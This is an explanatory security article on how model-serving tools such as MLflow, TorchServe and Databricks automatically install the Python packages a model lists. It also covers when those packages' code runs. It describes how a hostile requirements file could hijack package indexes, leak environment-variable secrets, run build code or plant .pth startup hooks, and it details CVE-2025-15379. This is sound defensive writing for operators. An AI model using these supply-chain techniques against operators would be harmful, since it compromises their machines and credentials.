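# Automatic Installation of the Python Packages That Machine-Learning Models Declare

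## Why do models come with a list of packages, and when does a package's code run?

A machine-learning model usually comes with a text file that lists the Python packages it needs. Most machine-learning software is written in Python, and a package is a bundle of Python code that its maintainers publish for others to reuse. Many serving tools, the programs that load a model and answer requests with its predictions, install everything on the list without anyone reviewing it. Automatic installation saves the operator, who loads and serves the model, a tedious job. It also gives the model author, who publishes the model and its list, a way to run code on the operator's machine. The maintainers of every package on the list, and of every package those packages need in turn, get the same ability.

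### Why the list exists

A trained model is mostly numbers, often millions or billions of them. Using the model takes code that reads the numbers, arranges them in the right structure and does the arithmetic, which libraries such as PyTorch or scikit-learn provide. The code has to match the numbers, so scikit-learn's guide *Model persistence* advises anyone who saves a model as a Python object to load it in an environment with the same packages, at the same versions, as the one that trained it. The library's developers do not support loading a model across versions. Doing so may work, but it may also produce different predictions or crash the process.

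Model authors therefore record versions, and some tools do the recording for them. One is MLflow, an open-source system for packaging and serving models. When an author saves a model, MLflow works out which packages the model's code needs and writes a requirements file, a text file usually named requirements.txt. For a small scikit-learn model the documentation gives this one:

```
mlflow==2.9.2
scikit-learn==1.3.2
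cloudpickle==3.0.0
```

Each line names a package and pins it to one exact version. The cloudpickle package saves Python objects to disk, and mlflow is on its own list because the code that loads the model belongs to it. MLflow writes the same information a second time as conda.yaml, which plays the same part for conda, an installer that handles Python itself as well as Python packages. Written for conda, the list above can look like this:

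```yaml
name: sklearn-model
channels:
- conda-forge
dependencies:
- python=3.9.8
- pip
- pip:
  - cloudpickle==3.0.0
  - scikit-learn==1.3.2
  - mlflow==2.9.2
```

Conda fetches Python and pip from conda-forge, a public collection of conda packages, and then passes the three indented lines to pip, Python's standard installer. So pip installs most of the packages with either file.

Models come with a list of packages to make them reproducible. According to MLflow's documentation, authors "normally won't need to worry about managing dependencies", because serving the model installs the recorded packages automatically. But the list doesn't have to match what the model needs. An author can add packages to the inferred list or replace it, and whoever serves the model installs the packages the author listed.

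### From three packages to dozens

Given a requirements file, pip works roughly as follows:

1. It reads the list. Most lines give a name and a condition on the version, though pip's *Requirements File Format* also allows web addresses, file paths and options for pip itself.
2. It queries a package index, a server from which an installer downloads packages. The default is PyPI, the public index for Python. An operator can configure others.
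3. It chooses versions, taking the newest one that meets the conditions. A pin leaves only one candidate.
4. It adds dependencies. The packages that the file names are direct dependencies. Those packages need others, the transitive dependencies, and pip looks these up and chooses versions for them too, until nothing is missing.
5. It downloads a file for each package.
6. It builds what needs building. A wheel is a package ready to unpack, and pip skips this step for it. A source distribution is a package that pip must first build on the installing machine.
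7. It unpacks the wheels into a folder named site-packages, dependencies before the packages that need them.

A short list becomes long once dependencies are added, as the table below shows for the three-line file. The packages under scikit-learn appear in MLflow's example of a fully written-out list. Those under mlflow come from Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source packages, and are the dependencies of mlflow 2.0.1 on Linux, an older release than the pinned one.

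| Why pip installs them | Packages added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The file names them | mlflow, scikit-learn, cloudpickle | 3 |
| scikit-learn needs them | numpy, scipy, joblib, threadpoolctl | 7 |
| mlflow needs them | alembic, click, databricks-cli, docker, entrypoints, Flask, gitpython, gunicorn, importlib-metadata, Jinja2, markdown | 18 |
| Flask, Jinja2, gitpython and docker need them, directly or at one remove | Werkzeug, itsdangerous, MarkupSafe, gitdb, smmap, requests, urllib3, certifi, idna, charset-normalizer | 28 |

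The true total is higher, since mlflow needs more packages than those shown and the bottom row shows the dependencies of only four of them. Newer releases add another layer of dependencies. In a pip log that the data company Databricks publishes with an example, mlflow 2.21 requires a smaller package, mlflow-skinny, which requires databricks-sdk, protobuf and click.

The pins cover three of the 28 packages. For the other 25, pip installs the newest release available that day within the limits that the other packages set, so the same three lines can install different code from one week to the next.

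### When the code runs

Installing a Python package can run its code. The code can run when the package is built, when it is imported, or when the Python interpreter starts.

Only source distributions need a build. According to pip's *Build System Interface*, pip creates a temporary environment, installs the packages that the build requires, and calls a build backend, a program that the source distribution specifies, to produce the metadata and then a wheel. The backend is very often setuptools, which runs the package's setup.py, an ordinary Python program that can do anything the user who started pip can do. The documentation's "build isolation" uses a temporary folder to prevent version conflicts between the build's packages and the operator's. It does not stop the build from reading files or opening network connections. The packages that the build requires are a further concern because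 they appear neither in the model's list nor in the table above, and a source distribution may specify them by web address.

Build code can run before pip has decided what to install. pip needs a package's metadata to learn its dependencies, and for a source distribution it may have to call the build backend to get that metadata. For a bare source folder, according to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, pip calls the backend before it starts choosing versions, to learn the package's name and version. Asking pip for a preview can therefore run the code an operator wanted to inspect first, which is why the blogger zahlman, in *Python packaging*, advises never using pip to download or "dry-run" an untrusted source distribution.

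*Python Package Installation Attacks*, an article by the security company Veracode, explains that a wheel is a renamed zip file, which pip installs by unpacking it, without running any code from it. But a wheel can depend on a package that exists only as a source distribution, the article adds, and one such package anywhere in the dependency tree is enough for code to run during installation. Conda's prebuilt packages can also carry scripts. Conda's *Adding pre-link, post-link, and pre-unlink scripts* describes scripts that conda runs just before or just after it installs a package. Rattler-build, a newer tool for making conda packages, still supports post-link scripts, though its documentation heavily discourages them.

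Attackers have used the build heavily. Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, labeled the suspicious statements in 370 packages drawn at random from a registry of more than 9,500 that PyPI had removed as malicious. Of the 2,962 labels, 86.0% were in setup.py. Among the labels that record how an attack starts, 266 concern installation and 25 concern import. Because these figures count labels, a long, messy setup.py counts for more than a short one, and the registry includes only malware that was detected. An earlier study, cited by Toda and Mori (2026) in *CHASE*, counted packages instead and found that 87.6% of malicious packages acted either at installation through setup.py or at import.

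Most programmers would expect a package's code to run when a program imports it. Python then runs the package's top-level code, starting with a file named `__init__.py`. Installing a wheel does not import the package, but loading a model can, because the model's code imports its libraries and those import theirs. If nothing imports a package, its code does not run through imports. Python 3.15, released on October 9, 2026, lets programmers mark an import as lazy, which delays running the package's code until the program first uses the package. Python's release notes describe this as a way to speed up startup. It is not a defense, because the code still runs on first use.

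Startup hooks are less well known and, for an operator, worse. Each time the interpreter starts, it loads a standard module named site, which looks through site-packages for files ending in .pth. These files are meant to add folders to Python's search path for code, but according to the documentation for Python's *site* module, Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word import. A semicolon lets the file's author fit a whole program on that line. The module then tries to import sitecustomize.py and usercustomize.py, which are meant for administrators and users to write, though a package can supply them too. If a wheel puts a .pth file or a sitecustomize.py into site-packages, Python will run it at every later start, whether or not any program imports the package. The Real Python tutorial *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* describes a release of LiteLLM,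 a library for calling language models, that did this in October 2026. Starting Python with the `-S` option turns the hooks off, but it also turns off the normal setup of site-packages that most programs rely on.

Python's developers are partway through changing this mechanism. Warsaw (2026), in *PEP 829*, a formal proposal to change the language, argued that import lines in .pth files had already been used in supply-chain attacks. Python 3.15 adds a replacement, files ending in .start, which can only point to a function inside an installed package. An auditor can follow that reference to ordinary code to see what will run, where previously there might have been one opaque line. Import lines still work for now, unless a matching .start file exists, and Python will begin to ignore them in version 3.18. A hostile package can still run code at startup once it is installed. The Python Steering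 Council's *PEP 829* decision accepted the change and asked Warsaw to state explicitly that this threat was unchanged.

Installing a model's packages is enough to run the build code of every source distribution among them and to leave any startup hooks in place for the next launch of Python. Import code runs later, when a program imports the package. With a serving tool this is usually soon, since a model server is normally a Python program, so launching it runs the hooks and loading the model performs the imports. The timing still affects which machine is exposed. Build code runs wherever the installation happens, which may be a build server with its own passwords and access tokens, while import code and startup hooks can run on the machine that answers requests if the packages are copied there.

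### Who has to be trustworthy

An operator relies on everyone who can put code in front of one of those moments, or change which code arrives:

- The model author, who writes the list and usually supplies the model file and some code too.
- The maintainers of every package in the tree, 28 or more in the example, and of any tools that the builds require. Relying on maintainers means relying on the security of their accounts and release systems. It can also mean relying on their successors, because PyPI's rules allow someone new to take over the name of an unmaintained package, as Toda and Mori point out.
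- The package index, which supplies the files. PyPI lets anyone upload, so the presence of a package there is evidence that somebody registered the name and of little else.
- The operator's own configuration, which settles where pip looks. pip checks every index it has, with no order of priority, and its documentation warns that adding an extra index for private packages is unsafe, since a stranger can publish the same name on the public one.

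Of these, the operator controls only the configuration and may know the model author by reputation. Very few operators could name the maintainer of smmap. It is installed because gitdb requires it, gitdb is installed because gitpython requires it, and so on up to mlflow.

### Why safe weight formats leave this route open

Much of the advice about using other people's models concerns the model file. A file in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, can run arbitrary code when a program loads it, and scikit-learn's developers tell users never to load a pickle file from an untrusted source. The safetensors format, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, avoids this problem because its files have no place for code. Each file holds a header with the name, type and shape of each array, followed by the numbers.

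A safer file format reduces the risk from the weights file but does not change the list of packages. The model still needs a library to turn its weights into predictions, its author still declares which one, and a tool that installs the listed packages will do so whatever format the weights are in. A model with harmless weights can therefore still list a hostile package. The scikit-learn guide describes a similar format, skops.io, which avoids pickle and loads only the types that it or the user trusts. The guide rates skops.io as more secure than pickle but notes that it requires the same environment as training, so the packages are still needed.

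ONNX, another format in that comparison, can eliminate much of the package list because it stores the computation together with the numbers. A general-purpose runtime can then execute the model in a small environment that need not include Python, and the operator can choose that runtime without consulting the author's requirements file. However, the converter handles core scikit-learn but not all of its models, and custom components take extra work. ONNX files can also represent arbitrary computations, so the guide recommends running them in a sandbox.

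## Which serving tools install a model's packages, and at what moment?

Some serving tools install a model's packages while building a container image, a file that holds a program and everything it needs, which any number of servers can run. Others install the packages each time a server starts or loads a model. MLflow can do either, depending on the command. At least one tool installs no packages until the operator turns the feature on.

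### What MLflow writes down when an author saves a model

To start the list, MLflow loads the model in a second Python process and records which packages that process imports. If the author has supplied an example input, MLflow also makes a prediction, because some models import a library only when they predict. MLflow then adds itself to the list if it isn't already there.

This method misses some packages. MLflow's documentation lists dependency issues among the most common deployment problems, and the model's author usually fixes them by adding the missing package by hand. Handwritten entries are therefore normal, so an operator can't treat a listed package as a sign of an attack just because the model doesn't obviously use it.

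Some lines in a model's package list make pip install from sources other than the public index, PyPI. An author can put a wheel inside the model's own folder and list it by its path, such as `code/custom_package.whl`. pip then installs the package from disk, so PyPI cannot remove it if it turns out to be malicious. MLflow's developers offer this option for development but advise against it in production. If the author manages the project with uv, a newer package installer that keeps a lockfile, MLflow takes the list from the lockfile instead of from the imports. If the lockfile contains private indexes, MLflow copies their addresses to the top of the list as `--extra-index-url` lines. An operator who installs from that list will query the author's indexes as well as their own.

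Saving a model can also run package code on the author's machine. When the list holds two different conditions on the same package, MLflow runs pip with `--dry-run` to check that they are compatible. This may run the build code of a source distribution, as the previous section explained.

MLflow writes the finished list to requirements.txt and conda.yaml. It uses a third file, python_env.yaml, to rebuild the environment without conda. In MLflow's example for the scikit-learn model above, this file gives the Python version and refers to requirements.txt for the model's packages. Under `build_dependencies`, it also pins pip, setuptools and wheel, the tools that build and install packages. MLflow installs these three first, so the model author also chooses the version of pip that installs everything else. An author who hasn't updated pip for two years passes the old version on to the operator,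 along with any flaws that pip's developers have fixed since.

The list can change after the author saves the model. The command `mlflow models update-pip-requirements`, described in MLflow's *Command-Line Interface*, adds or removes packages in both files without changing the model. It doesn't work on models in MLflow's registry, a catalog of approved versions that MLflow treats as read-only. For a model in ordinary storage, anyone who can write to the folder can change what the next operator installs.

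### What happens when an operator serves it

To serve the model, an operator types `mlflow models serve` and the model's address. With the default settings the command does roughly this:

1. It fetches the model's folder if the folder is not already on the machine.
2. It reads python_env.yaml and creates a virtual environment, a separate folder of packages, with the Python version given there.
3. It installs pip, setuptools and wheel at the author's versions.
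4. It installs everything in requirements.txt, with all the transitive dependencies.
5. It starts a web server inside the new environment and loads the model.

The operator decides only to serve the model, and the command then installs the packages its author declared. The `--env-manager` option sets how the command builds the environment. The default, `virtualenv`, installs the packages, as do `uv` and `conda`. Only `local` skips the installation and uses whatever the machine already has.

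The command `mlflow models predict` does the same preparation but makes one set of predictions instead of starting a server. MLflow's developers present it as a way to check a model before deployment and advise model authors to test in a "sandbox environment". Databricks' *Pre-deployment validation for Model Serving* also recommends the Python version of the command and describes the environment it builds as isolated. Both descriptions are fair with respect to version conflicts, but a virtual environment, like pip's build isolation, doesn't limit what code can do. An operator who uses this test to check whether an unfamiliar model is safe will already have installed its packages and run their code.

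That code can also read more than the model's folder. By default, MLflow passes all of the operator's environment variables to the process that makes the predictions. These are settings that a program inherits from whatever starts it, and many developers keep passwords and access keys in them. The operator can override particular values with the `extra_envs` argument, but this helps only if they remember which ones are sensitive. MLflow's general routine for running a command in a rebuilt environment also first copies every variable, then adds several more on Databricks.

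The third command, `mlflow models build-docker`, installs the packages earlier, when it builds an image. The image is based on Ubuntu Linux by default and contains the model, its packages and the server, so containers started from it already have the packages.

The exception is when an operator runs `build-docker` without specifying a model and attaches a model folder when the container starts. The image can't contain that model's packages because the model wasn't specified at build time, so with the default settings any installation has to wait until the container starts. The same is true of `mlflow sagemaker build-and-push-container`, which builds an image for Amazon's SageMaker service and has no option for naming a model. An operator who wants everything fixed at build time therefore has to include the model in the image.

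### Loading a model in a running program installs nothing

Many people never use these commands and instead call `mlflow.pyfunc.load_model()` from a notebook or their own program. This function doesn't install packages. It loads the model into the calling Python process and uses the packages already there. If the installed versions differ from those used in training, MLflow prints a warning that lists the mismatched packages. If a package is missing, the import fails.

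MLflow's `get_model_dependencies()` function downloads the model's list of packages and prints a `pip install` command for the user to run. The user can read the list first, but anyone who runs the command without checking gets the same packages that `mlflow models serve` would install. Databricks' instructions for testing a model by hand also have the user create an environment from `conda.yaml` and activate it before calling `load_model()`.

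Some other MLflow functions appear only to load a model but can also install its packages. One internal routine returns an object with the usual `predict` method. If the routine's environment setting is anything other than `local`, it first builds a new environment with the model's packages and starts a server there, and the object only forwards requests to that server. The function `spark_udf`, which applies a model to data on a Spark data-processing cluster, accepts the same kind of setting, according to Databricks' *Log model dependencies*. When reviewing code that uses MLflow, looking for the `env_manager` argument is safer than relying on the function's name.

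### TorchServe leaves the decision to the operator

TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models that Amazon and Meta ran jointly, by contrast does not install a model's packages by default. A model arrives as a .mar file, a zip archive of the model and its supporting files, and the author can include a requirements file. TorchServe installs the packages listed there only if the operator sets `install_py_dep_per_model=true`, as PyTorch's *Custom Service* explains. PyTorch's *Troubleshooting Guide* has an entry for users who added a requirements file and found that nothing was installed.

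The setting applies to the whole server, despite the words "per model" in its name. An operator who turns it on for one trusted model also turns it on for every archive the server loads afterward. By default, the server accepts archives from any web address or local path, according to PyTorch's *Advanced configuration*. Recent versions make this harder for an outsider to exploit. They require an access token and, as PyTorch's developers explain, disable changes to the set of models through the server's interface unless the operator allows them.

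An environment variable can also turn the installation on, if the operator has allowed TorchServe to take its settings from environment variables. These variables override the configuration file, so a line reading `install_py_dep_per_model=false` in config.properties is good evidence, but not proof, that installation is off.

When the setting is on, TorchServe installs the packages while it prepares the model. PyTorch's *FAQ'S* lists the setting as one reason a model can be slow to initialize. TorchServe's developers meant the setting for local development and for SageMaker, and they tell everyone else running TorchServe in production to install packages in advance. The archive may also include packages in zip or tar.gz format, each listed in the requirements file. These packages are not wheels, so pip has to build them, and their build code runs on the model server.

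TorchServe's worker processes, which load models and answer requests, can read all of the server's environment variables by default. PyTorch's developers warn that these may include credentials for Amazon's cloud, and they provide a filter, `blacklist_env_vars`, to hide variables by name. Their warning is about the code that authors write for their models, but the packages a model imports run in the same workers and can read the same variables.

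PyTorch no longer maintains the project and, according to its notice, plans no updates, bug fixes or security patches. The cautious default and any flaws in the code behind it will therefore remain.

### Cloud services, clusters and Truss

TorchServe's developers expected operators to turn the setting on in SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and serving models. They made this exception partly because TorchServe, according to the same FAQ, grew out of SageMaker's need to load and unload large numbers of models kept in cloud storage. Nobody can install the right packages ahead of time without knowing which models a server will have to host.

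Amazon's *Source code for sagemaker.core.utils.install_requirements* shows that the SageMaker library installs listed packages by running `pip install -r requirements.txt` with the same Python that is running the installer. The packages therefore go into the existing environment instead of a fresh one. pip uses its normal index, PyPI, unless the operator has specified a private repository in Amazon's CodeArtifact service. If the operator has specified one but the code has no tool for logging in to it, the installation stops with an error, which is safer than falling back to PyPI.

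Databricks hosts MLflow models through a service called Model Serving. It automatically installs the public PyPI packages in a model's requirements.txt and can also install packages from a private mirror, according to Databricks' *Use custom Python libraries with Model Serving*. In a standard deployment, the service builds a container image when the operator deploys the model.

Databricks' *Express deployments for model serving endpoints* describes a newer alternative that does this work earlier, at registration, when someone enters the model in the company's catalog. When the author saves and registers the model from a Databricks notebook, Databricks packages whatever the author has installed in that session. It later restores this package on top of a fixed set of libraries, so the server gets the versions that the author tested. By default, registration also installs the model's listed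 packages in the notebook's environment to check that they work. A bad package's code therefore runs first on the machine behind the author's notebook, with access to whatever that session can reach.

Databricks can generate a notebook for a batch job, which runs a model over stored data instead of answering requests. The notebook contains code that installs the model's requirements each time the job sets up its environment. The install command is visible, so a person could read the list of requirements first, but nobody is watching when the job runs on a schedule.

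Ray Serve, the serving library of the Ray system for running Python on many machines, keeps the package list in the application instead of the model's folder. A developer writes the list under `runtime_env`, in a configuration file or in the code, and Ray installs the packages when it sets up the application. Different parts of one application can have different lists, and an example in Ray's *Handle Dependencies* runs two versions of the requests package side by side.

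Since the list comes from the application, the person who writes it may well work for the operator, but that helps only if they write it carefully. In another of Ray's examples, the list contains torch and transformers with no version for either. Ray's developers recommend `runtime_env` as a way to keep all the machines in a cluster consistent. A list like this gives every machine the same package names, but a machine that joins next month may install newer releases. Ray's developers also advise against installing packages from source on a running cluster, because a build can be slow and use up the cluster's resources. Following this advice also keeps build code off the machines that serve requests.

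Truss, a packaging tool from the hosting company Baseten, installs a model's packages during the image build. The model's author lists the packages in config.yaml or points to a separate file, which can be a pip requirements file, a pyproject.toml or a uv lockfile. To protect its own server from incompatible versions, Baseten limits the versions of packages that the server needs, such as numpy and fastapi. The build fails if the model's list asks for a version outside those limits. The limits do not apply to packages that the server does not use.

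### Why the moment matters

The requirements file from the previous section pins three packages and leaves pip to choose versions of at least 25 others during installation. When the packages are installed in an image, pip chooses once, and every server that runs the image gets the same packages, even if it restarts six months later. With installation at load, pip chooses again for each new replica, one of several identical servers that share the work. If a maintainer publishes a new release of one of the 25 on Wednesday, replicas started on Tuesday and Thursday can run different code while serving the same model under the same version number.

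The time of installation also affects how likely an operator is to install a malicious release that is available only briefly. Suppose a malicious release of a transitive dependency stays on the index for six hours. If one team builds an image once a week at a random time, the chance that its build falls within those six hours is 6 in 168, or about 3.6%. If a second team installs packages at load and starts twenty replicas a day, evenly spread, about five will start during the attack. These numbers are invented, but in general, a service that installs unpinned packages more often will encounter more short-lived attacks.

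If the weekly image build falls within the six hours, every replica gets the malicious package and keeps it until somebody builds a new image, even after the index removes the package. The team that installs at load would be rid of it once the affected replicas had been replaced. On balance the image still seems better, mainly because an operator can scan it before any server runs it and, after an incident, can open it to see exactly which versions were in use. A replica that installed its own packages may leave no record once it shuts down.

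Testing also works better with an image, provided that the tested image is the one deployed. If an operator tests a model with `mlflow models predict` and the deployment later installs from the same list again, as a standard Databricks deployment does, the deployed packages may differ from the tested ones. Databricks' developers acknowledge that the serving environment in a standard deployment may not match the training environment, and they offer express deployment as the remedy.

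When packages are installed at load, production machines need a connection to a package index and can't start if the index is down. The packages' build code also runs on machines that hold customers' requests and production credentials. Installing the packages while building an image moves that risk to the build machine, which may also hold valuable credentials, but an operator can more easily restrict the permissions of a build than those of a live service.

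MLflow's own environments fall somewhere between the two. MLflow names a conda environment after a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text such as the contents of conda.yaml. The source code of MLflow's `predict` function contains a to-do comment about adding an option to force the re-creation of an environment, which implies that MLflow reuses an environment it has already built. A machine that built its environment in March could then still use March's packages in June, while a new machine installs June's. Both environments would have the same name, because the hash is computed from the list of requirements and not from the packages that pip chose to satisfy it.

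### The tools compared

The table below describes the tools' default settings, and "PyPI" means the index pip uses unless someone configures another. The last column includes the credentials that package code can reach, where a tool's code or documentation shows this.

| Tool | List it reads | Moment of installation | On by default? | Default index | Where it runs, and with what access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
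| MLflow `serve` and `predict` | python_env.yaml and requirements.txt | Before the server or the prediction starts | Yes | PyPI | Operator's machine, with the operator's environment variables |
| MLflow `build-docker`, given a model | The same two files | Image build | Yes | PyPI | Image build started by the operator |
| MLflow `load_model` | None | Never | No installation | None | Existing Python process |
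| TorchServe | requirements.txt in the .mar archive | Model initialization | No | PyPI | Model server; workers see all its environment variables |
| SageMaker | requirements.txt | Model initialization, where TorchServe's setting is on | Depends on the container | PyPI | Container on Amazon's cloud; Amazon credentials if it uses CodeArtifact |
| Databricks, standard | requirements.txt | Image build at deployment | Yes | PyPI | Databricks' image build |
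| Databricks, express | Model's list and the notebook's added packages | Registration | No, the author requests it | PyPI | Author's notebook, with that session's access |
| Ray Serve | `runtime_env` in the application | When Ray sets up the application | Only if the developer writes a list | PyPI | Machines in the operator's cluster |
| Truss | config.yaml, or a file it points to | Image build | Only if the author writes a list | PyPI | Baseten's image build |

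## What can a hostile package list do by itself?

A model's author, or anyone else with permission to edit its files, can attack an operator through the package list alone, leaving the weights and the model's own code harmless. MLflow's developers advise against editing the lists by hand, but only because MLflow overwrites the changes when the author next saves the model, and an attacker has no reason to save it again.

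### A requirements file contains instructions for pip

According to pip's documentation, each line of a requirements file specifies either something to install or arguments to `pip install`, so a single line can change how the whole installation runs. The table shows the kinds of line that matter most to an operator, with placeholders for the addresses.

| Line in the file | What pip does |
|---|---|
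| `numpy==1.26.4` | Looks for this version of numpy on the configured indexes |
| `urllib3 @ <web address>` | Downloads the file at that address and installs it as urllib3 |
| `helper @ git+<repository address>@main` | Fetches the repository's main branch and builds a package from it |
| `./code/helper.whl` | Installs a wheel that came with the model |
| `-r <path or web address>` | Reads another requirements file and applies its lines too |
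| `--index-url <web address>` | Uses this index in place of the configured ones |
| `--extra-index-url <web address>` | Uses this index as well as the others |
| `--find-links <web address or folder>` | Also considers packages linked from this page or stored in this folder |
| `--no-binary <package>` | Refuses wheels for this package, so it has to build from source |

The second form is easy to misread because it starts with a familiar name. An example in pip's documentation pairs the name urllib3 with an address in the real project's repository. A hostile author can write a different address and put a package named urllib3 there. pip downloads the package from that address and doesn't look for urllib3 on PyPI.

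According to pip's *VCS Support*, a line that points to a Git repository can name a branch, a tag or a commit. A branch gives the newest code, so pip may install code written after a reviewer checked the repository. The repository's owner can also move a tag to different code. Only a full commit hash identifies one fixed version. pip also accepts references such as `refs/pull/123/head`, which on GitHub means code that somebody has proposed to a project and that its maintainers may never have looked at. The line would show the address of a genuine, well-known repository, but a stranger could have written the code. In all these cases pip builds the package on the installing machine, and the build runs code from the package. This requires Git, which a small container image may not have.

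MLflow uses the `-r` option in python_env.yaml to point to requirements.txt. But pip also accepts a web address after `-r`. The real package list is then on someone else's server, whose owner can change it at any time.

The index options can do the most damage with the least text. pip-shims' *Source code for pip._internal.req.req_file*, which shows code from an older pip release, has an `--index-url` line replacing all the indexes pip would otherwise use, including any private ones. BoostSecurity's *pip*, an entry in the security company's catalog of build tools that attackers can misuse, adds that this line takes priority over environment variables and pip's configuration file, where a company would normally set the address of its internal mirror.

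An attacker can therefore keep suspicious names off the list. For example, they could add one `--index-url` line to the three-line scikit-learn file from the first section and leave its three pins unchanged. Every package name would still be genuine, but pip would request all 28 or more packages from the attacker's server, which can return anything under those names.

An `--extra-index-url` line is less obvious, because pip still queries PyPI and gets most packages there. But pip doesn't prioritize one index over another, so the attacker's index only has to offer a higher permitted version of one of the 25 packages that the file doesn't pin. Dependency confusion exploits the same rule, although in that case the extra index belongs to the operator and the attacker is an outsider.

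Other options weaken the operator's settings. `--trusted-host` makes pip accept a server that has no valid security certificate, and `--pre` lets pip choose pre-release versions. The older source code also suggests that `--no-binary` with a package's name can override the operator's general rule to install only wheels. The parser starts from pip's current settings for wheels and source distributions, which the option then changes.

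### A list can leak passwords before any package code runs

pip replaces text such as `${API_TOKEN}` in a requirements file with the value of that environment variable on the installing machine. pip's developers added this so that people could keep passwords and access tokens out of the file. The source code in pip-shims makes the replacement on every line, before pip works out what the line means, so the text can also be part of a web address. If a hostile author puts a variable's name into the address of their own server, pip will send them its value when it makes the request.

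The developers of pnpm (2026), a package installer for JavaScript, found the same problem in their own tool. An attacker could put the name of a variable that held a secret in a project's configuration file, and pnpm would send the secret to the attacker's server while working out which packages to install, without any package running code. pnpm no longer fills in variables in registry addresses and credentials that come from a project's own files. pip's documentation still describes filling in variables without this restriction.

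The attacker has to guess the variable's name, but cloud services and build systems mostly use standard names. Accepting only wheels doesn't help, since pip itself sends the request. A sandbox helps only if it blocks connections to unknown servers or contains no secrets.

### Channels, and three files that can disagree

The `channels` list in conda.yaml sets where packages come from. A channel is a collection of conda packages on a server, and anyone can set one up. MLflow's code writes conda-forge as the first channel and lets the author add more, but someone who edits the file can put a different channel first. By default, conda prefers packages from channels higher on the list. If a hostile channel were placed above conda-forge, conda would therefore install that channel's version of any needed package it offers, which could include Python itself.

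Operators can use a channel listed in a model's conda.yaml without noticing. Before version 1.18, MLflow listed a channel run by Anaconda in every conda.yaml unless the author excluded it. Anaconda later changed its terms so that some users needed a commercial license. MLflow's documentation now explains how to check an old model for this channel, because an operator may be using it unintentionally. This was not an attack, but a hostile channel listed in conda.yaml would reach operators in the same way.

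Channels matter only if the operator builds the environment with conda, which is not MLflow's default. MLflow can convert conda.yaml into an environment for pip. The conversion ignores the channels and keeps only Python, pip, setuptools and wheel from the packages listed for conda. But it keeps the whole section that conda would have passed to pip, so a hostile package listed there is installed either way.

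An MLflow model has three files that can list packages, and an attacker can change one without changing the others. In python_env.yaml, both `dependencies` and `build_dependencies` can list packages directly. When MLflow reads these fields, it checks that each is a list but doesn't check the contents. An operator who reads only requirements.txt could therefore miss a package that `mlflow models serve` will install.

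### CVE-2025-15379: running commands without a package

A flaw in MLflow, since fixed, let text in `python_env.yaml` run commands directly, without a malicious package. The flaw, CVE-2025-15379, was in `_install_model_dependencies_to_env()`, a function that prepares a container for serving a model, and it applied when the operator set `env_manager=LOCAL`. Elsewhere, `local` means that MLflow installs nothing, but this function installs the model's packages into the container's existing Python.

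The function inserted the entries from python_env.yaml into a command and gave it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The security company Aikido (2025) explains that the entries could contain characters such as semicolons and vertical bars, which a shell treats as the start of another command. Whoever wrote the file could therefore run any command on the machine that deployed the model.

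*CVE-2025-15379 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives a publication date of March 30, 2026. Aikido had already described the flaw on December 30, 2025, and listed MLflow 3.8.1 as the fix.

The advisories give different versions as the first to fix the flaw. MLflow's release notes for 3.8.1 list a security fix for "command injection via malicious model artifacts", but don't include the CVE number. *GHSA-r23q-823p-vmf7* (2026) and *PYSEC-2026-423*, both in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, also give 3.8.1. NVD's description and a third OSV entry, *CVE-2025-15379* (2026), give 3.8.2. *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in a Command ('Command Injection')*, from the security company Checkmarx, lists every version before 3.9.0rc0 as affected. The project's own release notes are the best evidence, so 3.8.1 is probably right.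 Version 3.9 is fixed according to all these advisories, so an operator can also upgrade to that version or later without settling the question.

The disagreement about older versions is more likely to mislead someone. NVD's description mentions only 3.8.0 as affected, but Aikido lists 2.17.2 through 3.8.0, and the first OSV advisory lists every release up to 3.8.0. An operator still running version 2.22 shouldn't conclude from NVD's description that that release is safe.

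Severity scores for the vulnerability range from 9.0 to 10.0 out of 10. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists 10.0 from NVD and from huntr, the bug-bounty site that issued the record, and 9.0 from the software company Red Hat. Checkmarx gives 9.8, as does Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, in *CVE-2025-15379* (2026). Red Hat's score is lower because it assumes that the attacker already needs some access and that someone else must act for the attack to work. At least the second assumption seems right, since somebody has to deploy the model.

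GCVE also records that a working demonstration of the attack exists. It includes an automated forecast, dated October 26, 2026, of about a 2.4% chance that someone would exploit the flaw in the following 30 days.

### The fix doesn't stop a hostile list

According to Aikido, MLflow now splits the text into separate arguments and passes them on without a shell, so a semicolon can no longer start a new command. But pip still installs the packages that the arguments specify. MLflow has to pass the arguments to pip because the normal entry, `-r requirements.txt`, is itself a pip option. An author can therefore still run a command by listing a package that runs it when pip builds the package or when the server imports it.

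Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15379* recommends that operators avoid `env_manager=LOCAL` or, if they can't, use only models from trusted sources and check `python_env.yaml` carefully. Avoiding the setting avoids the faulty function, but MLflow's default setting, `virtualenv`, still installs everything on the list into a new environment. Using trusted sources and checking the file help against both the faulty function and a hostile package list, as long as the person checking also reads `requirements.txt`.

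In April 2026, several people reported to huntr that the fix was incomplete and that similar flaws remained when MLflow uses virtualenv or conda. huntr's *mlflow / mlflow* marks these reports as duplicates or as closed by the people who sent them. A duplicate repeats someone else's earlier report, so the label doesn't show whether the flaws are real.

### Does the list matter if the model can already run code?

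A hostile list arguably adds nothing to the danger, because pickled weights can already run any code. An MLflow model can also include ordinary Python files, which MLflow makes available for import when it loads the model for serving.

The objection is largely correct for many models. Checking only the package list gives very little protection if an operator loads an author's pickles or custom code on the machine that installs the packages, with the same permissions. The operator then has to trust the author or isolate the model.

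Even when a model includes a pickle, which runs only where a program loads the model, a hostile package list may let an attacker run code on a separate machine where the packages are built. A company that isolates its model servers because it distrusts pickles may not have isolated its build machines.

The objection is wrong for operators who accept only safetensors or similar weights and refuse custom Python files. For them, automatic installation may be the only way left for the model's author to run code. Settings that restrict pickles don't prevent this. The reports on huntr mention one such MLflow setting, `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION`, but `mlflow models serve` installs the packages before it loads the model, so their build code runs before the setting could matter. Operators who ignore the author's list and use their own fixed environment don't have this problem.

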